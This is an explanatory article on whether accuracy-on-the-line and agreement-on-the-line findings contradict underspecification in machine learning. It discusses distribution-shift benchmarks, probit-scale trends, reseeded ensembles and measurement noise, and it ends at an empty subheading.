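# Accuracy-on-the-line and agreement-on-the-line as evidence against underspecification

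## What do underspecification and accuracy-on-the-line claim, and why do they seem to conflict?

Underspecification and accuracy-on-the-line are findings about how machine-learning models behave on data unlike their training data. Underspecification is the finding that one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently once the data change. Accuracy-on-the-line is the finding that, across large collections of models, accuracy on changed data is often an almost exact function of accuracy on the usual test. A related finding, agreement-on-the-line, concerns how often two neural networks give the same prediction. The first two seem to conflict because underspecification implies that the test score leaves open how a model will behave in use, while accuracy-on-the-line implies that the score nearly determines how accurate the model will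 be. Which finding holds for a given task matters because engineers mostly choose between models by test score.

### From known cameras to new ones

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and use a program called a classifier to identify the species in each photo. To build one, a team labels photos from its existing cameras, sets some aside, and picks a neural network and its settings. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights until the average error on the remaining photos is low, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Finally, the team runs a held-out test, scoring the finished model on the photos it set aside. These come from the same cameras as the training photos, in the same proportions, so the score measures in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern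 Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the training and validation routine a "pipeline" and the resulting model a "predictor". Some choices in the pipeline are arbitrary, such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order in which the photos arrive. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

Then the team takes the classifier to new sites. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, lists what differs from one camera trap to the next: illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of the animals. Such a change is a distribution shift, and accuracy on the new photos is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. On a dataset of 182 species, standard models scored 47.0 on known cameras and 31.0 on new ones. (The measure is macro F1, which runs here from 0 to 100 and gives rare species the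 same weight as common ones.)

Newer models still have the problem. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, was trained on African photos and reached 84.77% accuracy on African photos but 16.17% on American ones. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested several classifiers on 31,131 photos from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. A regional model that had never trained on data from those sources named the right species in 90.1% of cases. The global classifier SpeciesNet did so in 53.0%, partly because it gives coarser labels, such as the genus, when its confidence is low.

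Underspecification concerns differences between models that score equally on the held-out test, so none of these drops is yet an example of it. The *WILDS* team trained its camera-trap model several times, and scores varied about as much between runs on new cameras (a standard deviation of 1.3 points) as on old ones (1.4). All the runs got worse by similar amounts, so the drop doesn't show a difference between them. A gap like the one Fergus found isn't an example either, because those two classifiers came from different pipelines and training data.

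### Many models, one score

The definition applies to a pipeline, never to a single model. Write R(f) for the ID error of a model f, and F for all the models that the pipeline could return. The near-optimal set is then

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest achievable R + ε },

where ε is a margin too small for anyone to care about. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if F* holds many different models, so that training could end in any one of them with an equally good held-out score. The trouble comes when the members of F* differ in some way that matters in use, because the held-out test gives no ground for choosing among them. (The word has a newer and unrelated sense, vague requests to AI agents, as in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026).)

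Two models can score equally well on the original distribution while relying on different features. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of birds, which mostly appear in photos against natural backgrounds, and cars, which mostly appear in cities. A model that recognises the shape of a bird and a model that recognises foliage will both label nearly all such photos correctly, but their predictions will differ for a bird in a street. The foliage is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not under the shift. Nothing in the training data identifies it as spurious, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as a person who knows that the label refers to the animal. The paper also distinguishes underspecification from the older idea of a Rashomon set, which is the set of all models of a given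 class whose error on the original distribution alone is below a threshold.

A model can also fail at the new site for what D'Amour and colleagues treat as a structural reason. Suppose doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink before photographing them. The ink then carries information about the diagnosis that the lesion's appearance doesn't, so the classifier with the best ID accuracy must use it. Every top-scoring model fails in a clinic where doctors don't mark the skin, so choosing a different one doesn't help. The data or the training objective has to change. In an underspecified failure, by contrast, F* contains both good and bad models, and the pipeline returns one kind or the other by chance. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language summary of the work, explains that behaviour can vary between training runs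 even after engineers have dealt with the known problems of poor data and mismatched objectives.

The boundary between structural and underspecified cases is not always sharp. If using the ink raises ID accuracy by a tenth of a point, the best model uses it, but many models within a tenth of a point of the best do not. Whether this case counts as structural or underspecified depends on ε.

### Three checks on the variation

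Researchers run stress tests to find differences that the held-out test misses. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. The first splits the data into groups, such as night photos and day photos, and scores each group separately. The second scores the model on a shifted dataset, such as photos from the new cameras. The third alters individual inputs, for example by pasting the same zebra onto a different background, and records whether the prediction changes. A stress test doesn't have to measure accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, looks for risk models whose predictions don't move consistently in one direction as a single clinical variable rises.

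We should expect any set of models to vary somewhat on a stress test, so D'Amour and colleagues ask three questions about that variation. The first is whether models from one pipeline differ more on the stress test than on the held-out test. In *WILDS*, they barely do. Excluding two datasets that score only a small subgroup, the average standard deviation between repeated runs was 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 points ID. *WILDS* suggests this is because its training data span many cameras, hospitals or regions and its models were selected using a separate shifted validation set. Both supply some of the information that an underspecified pipeline lacks.

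D'Amour and colleagues next check whether ID performance predicts the variation. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two scores order the models. It is 1 when the orders match and near 0 when they are unrelated. A low value means that picking the run with the best held-out score gives no better stress-test performance than picking a run at random.

Finally, the differences should be systematic, reflecting different ways of solving the task rather than just measurement noise. On a test set of 2,000 photos, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so two equally good models can score a point or two apart by chance. Chance is a poor explanation, though, if one model reliably fails on snowy backgrounds and the other on night photos.

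### The line and its scale

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained a wide variety of models on data from one distribution. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that distribution (ID accuracy) and on data from a shifted one (OOD accuracy), then plotted one point per model. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line, across more than 3,000 models in all. The line usually lies below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so models lose accuracy under the shift, but by an amount that can be predicted from their ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues also define a formal property, which holds for a given pair of distributions and family of models when some increasing function of ID accuracy predicts the OOD accuracy of *every* model in the family to within a tolerance α. They conjecture that α is one percentage point for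 ERM-trained models on several well-known shifts, including the shift from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photos, to CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of its test set.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Raw accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight trend in raw accuracy would have to bend or break off near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It turns an accuracy into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The nine points from 90% to 99% thus take up more room than the thirty from 50% to 80%, which fits the experience that the last errors are the hardest to remove. The line then has the form

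Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset.

With an invented slope of 0.9 and offset of −0.3, a model at 90% ID accuracy should reach 80.3% OOD, and a model at 95% should reach 88.1%. A five-point difference in ID accuracy therefore corresponds to a difference of almost eight points OOD.

R-squared (R²) is the share of the variance in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, with 1 for a perfect fit. It also depends on which models are in the plot. Suppose models stray from the line by a standard deviation of 0.05 probit units, about 1.4 percentage points near 80% accuracy. If the models range from weak to strong, so that their OOD accuracies have an overall standard deviation of 0.5 units, R² is 0.99. If the plot includes only models with nearly the same ID accuracy, so that the line accounts for a standard deviation of 0.02 units, R² falls to about 0.14, even though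 the models stray as far from the line as before.

### A smear or a thin line

If models are plotted with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, an underspecified pipeline should produce a vertical spread of points, because its models have the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy. Accuracy-on-the-line predicts a narrow rising band, with little variation in OOD accuracy at any given ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) interpret the plots similarly in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They take a rising line as a sign of a mild shift and a vertical line as a sign of underspecification. A shapeless cloud also indicates underspecification, on a task where training settles on solutions of varying ID quality. A flat line at low OOD accuracy means that the shift is too severe for anything learned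 to transfer, and a falling line means that whatever raises ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy.

Miller and colleagues present their work against the background of older theory, which bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of distance between the distributions. If the distance is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have an OOD accuracy anywhere from 70% to 100%. Miller and colleagues then cite D'Amour and colleagues among the studies in which models with similar ID performance differed OOD, and contrast these results with the "much more regular pattern" that researchers had found on re-created test sets. In their appendix, they address the apparent disagreement and find "no clear contradiction", because some shifts show a clean trend and others do not.

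That answer separates the shifts that have a clean trend from those that don't. It leaves open what a clean trend rules out, which depends on what it means to say that ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy.

Accuracy-on-the-line may be a claim about averages, meaning that the models in a collection that have 90% ID accuracy have a mean OOD accuracy equal to the value on the line. Any fitted line can be read this way, even if individual models scatter considerably around it. The mean also depends on the collection, since a different set of models with 90% ID accuracy could have a different mean OOD accuracy.

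A stronger reading is that if one model beats another on the original test, it also beats it on the shifted one. People who choose models need this version, and Miller and colleagues endorse a form of it when they write that precise trends suggest stable rankings even though absolute accuracies are unstable. It follows from their conjecture when models are far apart on the line, but not when they are nearly tied, as the models in F* are. With a tolerance of one point, models with predicted OOD accuracies of 80.0% and 81.5% could score 81.0% and 80.5%, which reverses their order even though both are within the tolerance.

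The most demanding reading is about one model's behaviour on particular inputs. Accuracy measures how many errors a classifier makes, not which inputs it gets wrong, so if two classifiers each get 80% of the new photos right, there could be as many as 40% of the photos on which one is right and the other wrong. There is some reason to think the real figure is much lower. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, assume that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, and report that models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photo benchmark, satisfy the assumption. But "seldom" is an average over all inputs. If rhinos appear in one photo in a hundred, a classifier can miss every one of them, lose only one percentage point of accuracy, and make up for it by getting more impala right. It would then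 occupy the same spot on the plot as a classifier that finds the rhinos, even though it would be useless to a ranger who needs poaching alerts.

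## How strong is the linear trend, and across which models and shifts?

Researchers first noticed the trend while looking for overfitting. By 2018 they had spent almost a decade improving image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. The scores might have risen partly because people kept whatever happened to work on those particular photos. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

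CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and its photos come from a larger collection called Tiny Images. An earlier paper by the same team, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), says they started with CIFAR-10 partly because Tiny Images has much finer labels, which helped them match the mix of subjects within each class. Two team members did the labelling that students had done for the original. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 photos. For ImageNet, the team collected Flickr photos from a similar period and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed a given class, producing the 10,000 photos of ImageNet-V2.

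Classifiers scored lower on the new photos, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. Of the 15 models in the paper's summary, none moved more than three places. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if overfitting had caused the drop, since they came after the most tuning. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were probably slightly harder, though they couldn't rule out that overfitting had lowered every model's score by the same amount.

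The team built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how often the workers had picked each photo. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original, fell by 3.2 on a version with a higher selection threshold, and rose by 2.1 on the version made of the most frequently picked photos. The models lay close to a line on all three versions, though the line's height varied with the choice of photos.

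Better models look more robust when accuracy is measured in percentages, where the slope is 1.7, but not on the probit scale, where it is about 1. Each of the seven CIFAR-10 models in the summary drops by about 0.45 probit units, whether it starts at 85.6% or at 98.4%. Subtracting 0.45 from each old probit score and converting back to percentages gives all seven new scores to within half a point. The strongest model loses 2.9 points and the weakest 12.5 because the same distance in probit units covers fewer percentage points near 100%. Recht and colleagues also found that the probit scale fitted their ImageNet results better, over accuracies from 21% to 83%.

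Miller and colleagues say the same kind of pattern appeared in Yadav and Bottou's 2019 reconstruction of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and in a new test set for question answering.

### Ten shifts and 3,000 models

Re-created test sets differ only subtly from the originals, and most of the models in these early studies were convolutional networks, long the standard design for images. Miller and colleagues tested whether the linear trend held under larger shifts and across more varied models. They trained each model on data from the original distribution, varying the architecture, training set size, optimization algorithm, random seed and other settings, and plotted its accuracies on the original and shifted distributions on the probit axes described earlier.

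About 1,900 of the models were trained on CIFAR-10. The 100,000 evaluations count every test of every model, including snapshots saved during training. About two-thirds of them used CIFAR-10 or one of its variants, so there is much more evidence for small photos of ten classes than for anything else. The table lists the shifts with a clear reported trend.

| Trained on | Tested on | What changes | R² | Models |
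|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Re-created test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second re-creation, with different annotators | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Same classes, photos from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Nine shared classes, photos from ImageNet | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog over the test photos | 0.990 | 790 |
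| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Re-created test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, shifted | New background textures in rendered scenes | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS, shifted | Later satellite images, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, after pretraining on ImageNet | iWildCam-WILDS, shifted | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
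| iWildCam-WILDS, from scratch | iWildCam-WILDS, shifted | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

With an R² of 0.995, the scatter around the line is only 7% as large as the overall spread of the models. If that spread is 0.5 probit units, as in the earlier example, a typical model falls about one percentage point from the line near 80% accuracy. That is roughly the sampling error of a single score on CIFAR-10.1's 2,000 photos.

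YCB-Objects is the only task in the table that isn't classification. The model estimates the position and orientation of an object in a computer-rendered scene, and its estimate counts as correct if it misplaces the object's points by less than 10% of the object's diameter on average. The trend therefore also appears outside classification, although 39 models are a small sample.

In FMoW-WILDS, models classify satellite images into 62 types of land or building use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst, usually Africa, so it combines a change of period with a change of region. The linear fit is still almost as tight as on a re-created test set, which is probably the best evidence in the table that the trend extends to shifts engineers meet in practice.

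The evidence is weaker for iWildCam-WILDS, another such shift, which uses camera-trap photos. For models trained from scratch, the line leaves almost half of the variance unexplained. Some of this must be measurement error. The confidence intervals are wide because many species have ten or fewer photos in the test set but count as much as any other species in the macro F1 score. When Miller and colleagues fixed weight decay at zero, the interval of every model except AlexNet, a small network trained from scratch, crossed the fitted line. These results are compatible with a precise line, but intervals this wide would also hide real differences between models. Pretrained models follow a separate line. On some other shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found no precise trend.

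### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues then changed one part of training at a time. They used three kinds of model, chosen to cover low, medium and high accuracy: ridge regression, a linear model applied to the raw pixels; a random-feature model, which fits a linear model to randomly generated image features; and a ResNet, a deep convolutional network.

"Accuracy on the Line" varied the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, over wide ranges. The penalty on large weights in ridge regression ran from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁰, the number of random features from 1 to 16,384, and the depth of the ResNet from 18 to 101 layers. The paper also tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the data and cut the training set from 50,000 photos to as few as 1,000. Accuracy changed a great deal, but the models stayed on the previously fitted line. R² was above 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2,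 CINIC-10 and the fog images. On the satellite images, it was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for the worst region.

A network stopped early and a network trained to the end on a fraction of the data should have nearly the same OOD accuracy if they have the same ID accuracy. More training or more data of the same kind improves accuracy on the shifted photos, but only by the amount that the gain in ID accuracy implies. The 350 data points on training time are weaker evidence than 350 independent models would be, because they are all snapshots of one network.

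Nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines and random forests also lie on the line, although they have little in common with neural networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns no features and labels a photo by finding the training photos whose pixels differ least from it. Kernel machines compare photos using a fixed formula for similarity, and random forests combine the votes of many decision trees. Any explanation that relies on something special about deep networks or how they train is therefore incomplete.

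On ImageNet, Miller and colleagues ran a stricter version of this check by fitting the line only to standard neural networks, then testing it on a few weak classical models. These models fell near the line on ImageNet-V2, but the line predicted their accuracy less well on some other ImageNet test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied poses and settings. In earlier work on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues tested a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to fool a classifier. It also fell almost exactly on the line.

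### The one-point conjecture

Miller and colleagues call the formal property mentioned earlier the correlation property. For accuracy, an original distribution D, a shifted one D′ and a family of models M have it with tolerance α if some monotone function γ satisfies, for every model f in M,

| γ(accuracy of f on D) − accuracy of f on D′ | ≤ α.

In their conjecture for CIFAR-10.1, α is one percentage point and γ is the probit line,

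γ(a) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(a) + offset),

for models trained with ERM on the original training distribution. They propose the same for ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, for FMoW-WILDS and for similar shifts.

If the conjecture is true, two ERM models with the same ID accuracy can differ by at most two points in OOD accuracy, because each is within one point of the same prediction. There could then be very little underspecification in overall accuracy on those shifts.

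The conjecture requires much more than a high R². Among 1,060 models, one that missed the line by five points would refute the conjecture but barely change the R². The conjecture is also difficult to check because it concerns average accuracy over a whole distribution, which a test set only estimates. One of Recht and colleagues' ResNets scored 85.2% on CIFAR-10.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 83.5% to 86.7%. That interval is wider than the two-point band in which the model's accuracy should fall if the conjecture is true. Miller and colleagues describe their results as evidence for the conjecture, not proof.

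The restriction to ERM models trained only on ID data is essential. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied directly to CIFAR-10 follow a different trend, and it is easy to construct a classifier that leaves the line without any new data. The same ResNet scored 93.5% on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Replacing half of its answers with random guesses among the ten classes would lower its expected accuracy to about 52% on the old photos and 48% on the new ones. By the 0.45-unit rule, an ordinary model with 52% on the old photos would get only about 34% on the new ones. The altered classifier has no practical use, but it shows that one accuracy does not logically determine the other, so the regularity must come partly from the kinds of model that ordinary training produces.

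### Collections of near-equals

Results from newer collections are more mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength and reports that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated. Larger models did better OOD, but in the DeiT3 family, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was negative (−0.36) after controlling for ID accuracy. Size helped in that family only by raising ID accuracy, as accuracy-on-the-line would predict.

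Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They tested 3,000 vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, on ImageNet and eight shifted datasets. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. The correlation between rankings on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets was generally not very high, and they warn that the best architectures on ImageNet may do poorly elsewhere.

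In a shorter account of the project, *Vision Transformer NAS for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2024), the team divides the shifts into three types:

- **Algorithmic:** ImageNet-P, which applies mild perturbations such as small rotations, had the highest correlation with ID accuracy of all eight datasets. ImageNet-C, which adds heavier corruptions such as blur and fog, had a low one.
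- **Natural:** Correlations were low on all five datasets in this group, which include sketches, artistic renditions and photos selected because they fool classifiers.
- **Generative:** The correlation was also low on ImageNet-D, which consists of difficult images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Ho and colleagues point to the strength of the shift to explain this pattern, since images in ImageNet-P differ little from the originals. The type of shift doesn't explain it, because the highest correlation and one of the low ones both come from algorithmic shifts. The τ between a transformer's number of parameters and its accuracy also varied by dataset, averaging 0.46 on ImageNet, 0.45 on ImageNet-P, 0.27 on ImageNet-C and 0.59 on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that fool classifiers. On the generated images it was −0.08, so larger transformers had no advantage there.

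These low correlations don't contradict the high R² values in the table above, because the transformers were nearly tied in ID accuracy. Within the three size groups of 1,000 models each, the best and worst differed by only 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 points. On ImageNet's test set of 50,000 photos, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.18 points, so part of the ID ranking is chance, especially in the group that spans 0.56 points. The rank correlation in such a group would be modest even if every model lay close to a common line.

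Chance doesn't explain all the variation in OOD accuracy, however. Within the three groups, the gap between the best and worst OOD accuracy averaged 3.8, 4.9 and 2.7 points, and on one shift it reached 11.85. In the middle group, OOD accuracies formed two clusters, largely according to embedding dimension, the number of values used to represent each patch. Most models with 320 values fell in the lower cluster, and those with 384 or 448 tended to fall in the upper one. Architecture can therefore affect OOD accuracy more than small differences in ID accuracy would suggest.

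To save computing time, Ho and colleagues took all 3,000 transformers from three large networks, one per group. Each transformer inherited its weights from its large network, so the collection can't show how much separate training runs differ. Miller and colleagues instead trained their models separately.

The range of ID accuracy also matters in Recht and colleagues' ImageNet results. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 26.4 points below PNASNet, one of the best models of 2018, on the original test set and 28.2 points below it on the new one, so an engineer could safely have used the original test set to choose between them. PNASNet also beat its close relative NASNet by 0.4 points on the original test set, but both scored 72.2% on the new one.

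## Can models with equal test accuracy still differ when the line holds?

An engineer can find out how much models with similar held-out scores can differ by training the same network many times and changing only the random seed. The runs end up with nearly the same ID accuracy, and any real difference between them on a stress test is due to the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues did this on ImageNet with two sets of models, or reseeded ensembles. One consisted of 50 ResNet-50s (ResNets with 50 layers). The other consisted of 30 Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are larger networks trained first on a much bigger image collection and then fine-tuned (trained for a shorter time) on ImageNet.

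### Fifty copies of one network

The ResNet-50s averaged 75.9% on the ordinary ImageNet test set, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On the most severe level of pixelation in ImageNet-C, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 networks would differ by about half a point on the clean photos and by about 11 points on the pixelated ones. Sampling error can't produce a spread that wide, because its standard deviation is at most 0.22 points on a test set of 50,000 photos.

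On ObjectNet, which has unusual poses and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Miller and colleagues emphasize this contrast in their reply. They accept ImageNet-C as an example of underspecification, since accuracy on some of its corruptions also varied a lot among their own models. But they point out that ImageNet accuracy predicts ObjectNet accuracy across a wide range of networks.

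D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the seeds that gave higher accuracy on ImageNet gave higher accuracy on ObjectNet. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.22 for the ResNet-50s (approximate 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for the BiT models (0.13 to 0.71). The intervals are wide because there were so few models, and the ResNet-50 result is compatible with no relationship.

D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests to check whether the variation exceeded chance. These tests shuffle the labels that separate the groups and measure the variation again, many times over. If the real data vary more than almost all the shuffled versions, chance is a poor explanation. The results in medical imaging were mixed. By Miller and colleagues' account, D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in eye images, but for skin images the p-values in four domains were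 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. With four tests, there is about an 11% probability that at least one p-value will be 0.03 or lower even if all the variation is due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues also described that analysis as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues' largest ensemble came from genetics and involved no neural networks. It consisted of 1,000 polygenic risk scores, each of which estimates a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so several often carry almost the same information, and the choice of which one to include is arbitrary. The 1,000 scores differed in these choices. Which variants are inherited together varies between populations, so a substitute that works in one population may work badly in another. The rank correlation between performance in the original population and performance under the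 shift was 0.135. With 1,000 scores, that is clearly above zero, but the original ranking accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the shifted one.

### Why the correlation collapses

Correlations of 0.135 and 0.22 look irreconcilable with the R² values above 0.99 that Miller and colleagues report. They can come from the same line, though. Let x be a model's ID accuracy and y its OOD accuracy, both in probit units, and let e be the model's vertical distance from the line:

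y = slope × x + offset + e.

If e is unrelated to x, the variances add up:

variance of y = slope² × variance of x + variance of e.

R² is the first term on the right divided by the whole sum. The variance of x is large in a varied collection of models and tiny in a reseeded one, but the variance of e may be the same in both. Statisticians call the resulting drop in correlation among the reseeded models range restriction.

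This example uses an invented slope of 0.9 and an invented residual spread (the standard deviation of e) of 0.03 units. The reseeded collection has an ID spread of 0.0035 units, which corresponds to 0.11 points at 76% accuracy, as in the ResNet-50 ensemble.

| | Varied collection | Reseeded collection |
|---|---|---|
| ID spread | 0.35 | 0.0035 |
| OOD spread due to the line (0.9 × ID spread) | 0.315 | 0.00315 |
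| Residual spread | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| R² | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.995 | 0.10 |

At an OOD accuracy of around 70%, 0.03 units is about one percentage point, so the reseeded models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of about one point. The best and worst of 50 models would be almost five points apart, even though their ID scores are nearly identical. An R² of 0.99 therefore doesn't rule out underspecification.

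### How much of the ID difference is real?

A low correlation among reseeded models doesn't prove underspecification either, because their ID scores may differ mostly by chance. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. He then split the test set into halves of 5,000 photos. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost none of their advantage carried over to new photos of the same kind.

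Fully trained runs make nearly independent errors. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of the runs classified one photo correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 36.2% of 60.7%, or 21.97%, would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. A run's test score therefore behaves like the average of thousands of coin flips, each with its own bias, and some runs score higher than others by chance.

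This gives a way to remove the noise. If pᵢ is the share of runs that get photo i wrong and n is the number of photos, the coin flips alone produce a variance of

(1/n²) × sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Jordan subtracts this from the variance of the measured scores and multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which is almost exactly 1. This gives an unbiased estimate of the variance between runs in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of such photos. On CIFAR-10, the measured standard deviation was 0.149 points, and the coin flips accounted for 0.145. Squaring these to get variances, subtracting, and taking the square root leaves a standard deviation of 0.033 points in true accuracy.

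This holds only if training runs long enough. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, so some runs really were better than others. An engineer also couldn't usefully tune the seed, because in long training runs, multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 changed the finished network's predictions almost as much as a new seed did.

Jordan then trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%. The measured standard deviation in accuracy was 0.118 points, close to the 0.11 of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s, but the true standard deviation was only 0.034 points. If the ResNet-50s were similar, most of their ID differences were noise as well.

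That limits how high the correlations could have been. With a true spread of 0.034 points and a measured one of 0.118, measured ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of only about 0.29 with true ImageNet accuracy. Its correlation with ObjectNet accuracy couldn't be much higher, even if every network lay exactly on the line. So the ResNet-50s' correlation of 0.22 on ObjectNet isn't evidence against the line. It isn't good evidence for the line either, because Jordan found no significant correlation between the same two test sets with 20 times as many networks.

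### The spread differs from shift to shift

Because the correlation is uninformative, the remaining dispute is about the residual spread, in percentage points or probit units. Jordan estimated the true spread between his 1,000 networks on ImageNet and four other test sets. The last column converts each estimate into the expected gap between the best and worst of 50 runs, assuming a normal distribution.

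| Test set | What it contains | True standard deviation (points) | Expected gap among 50 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photos | 0.034 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-created test set | 0.071 | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual poses and settings | 0.179 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 0.181 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 | 1.16 |

These networks have almost the same true ID accuracy, so nearly all of their OOD spread is residual spread. On ImageNet-V2, this spread is consistent with the conjecture that every ordinary model lies within one point of the line, since the expected gap even among all 1,000 runs is less than half a point. ImageNet-V2 also provides a real example of range restriction, because R² was 0.996 across Miller and colleagues' 219 varied models but below 0.01 across Jordan's 1,000 reseeded ones.

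On the other three shifts, the differences between seeds are real and at least five times as large as on ImageNet, but still small in absolute terms. A tolerance of one point would cover almost all the runs, even on the sketches. Under the most severe pixelation, however, the scores of networks with almost equal ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so no function of ID accuracy could predict every network's score to within one point. D'Amour and colleagues' strongest ImageNet example thus comes from an artificial corruption, and the spread on the natural shifts is much smaller.

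Jordan's networks don't seem to differ in any general kind of robustness. Almost every pair of test sets had an R² below 0.01, including the pair of ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, so a seed that did well on one shift was generally no more likely to do well on another. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with an R² of 0.14, which Jordan suggests is because both contain many sketch-like images. If so, some runs happened to learn features that suit drawings. The ordinary test set can hardly show which runs those are, since training photos contain few drawings. Choosing a seed by its accuracy on sketches would probably help a little on other drawings and not at all on ObjectNet.

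*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024) offers one explanation for why the spread grows with the shift. It distinguishes shifts that change the proportions of things already present in the training data (in-support) from shifts that introduce things the training data lack (out-of-support). It then analyses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Training adjusts a weight only if its feature varies in the training data. If a feature never appears, its weight keeps its random starting value. This has no effect until the feature appears in new data, when the classifier's prediction depends partly on the random seed.

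Jordan takes his result as support for this theory because the variance on ImageNet-Sketch, an out-of-support shift, is 13 times that on ImageNet-V2, an in-support shift. The comparison fits the theory but can't isolate the cause, because sketches also differ much more from the training photos than a re-created test set does. The higher variance could come from the size of the shift or from its being out-of-support. Jordan writes in the main text that the reason is unknown.

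### Other tasks and other arbitrary choices

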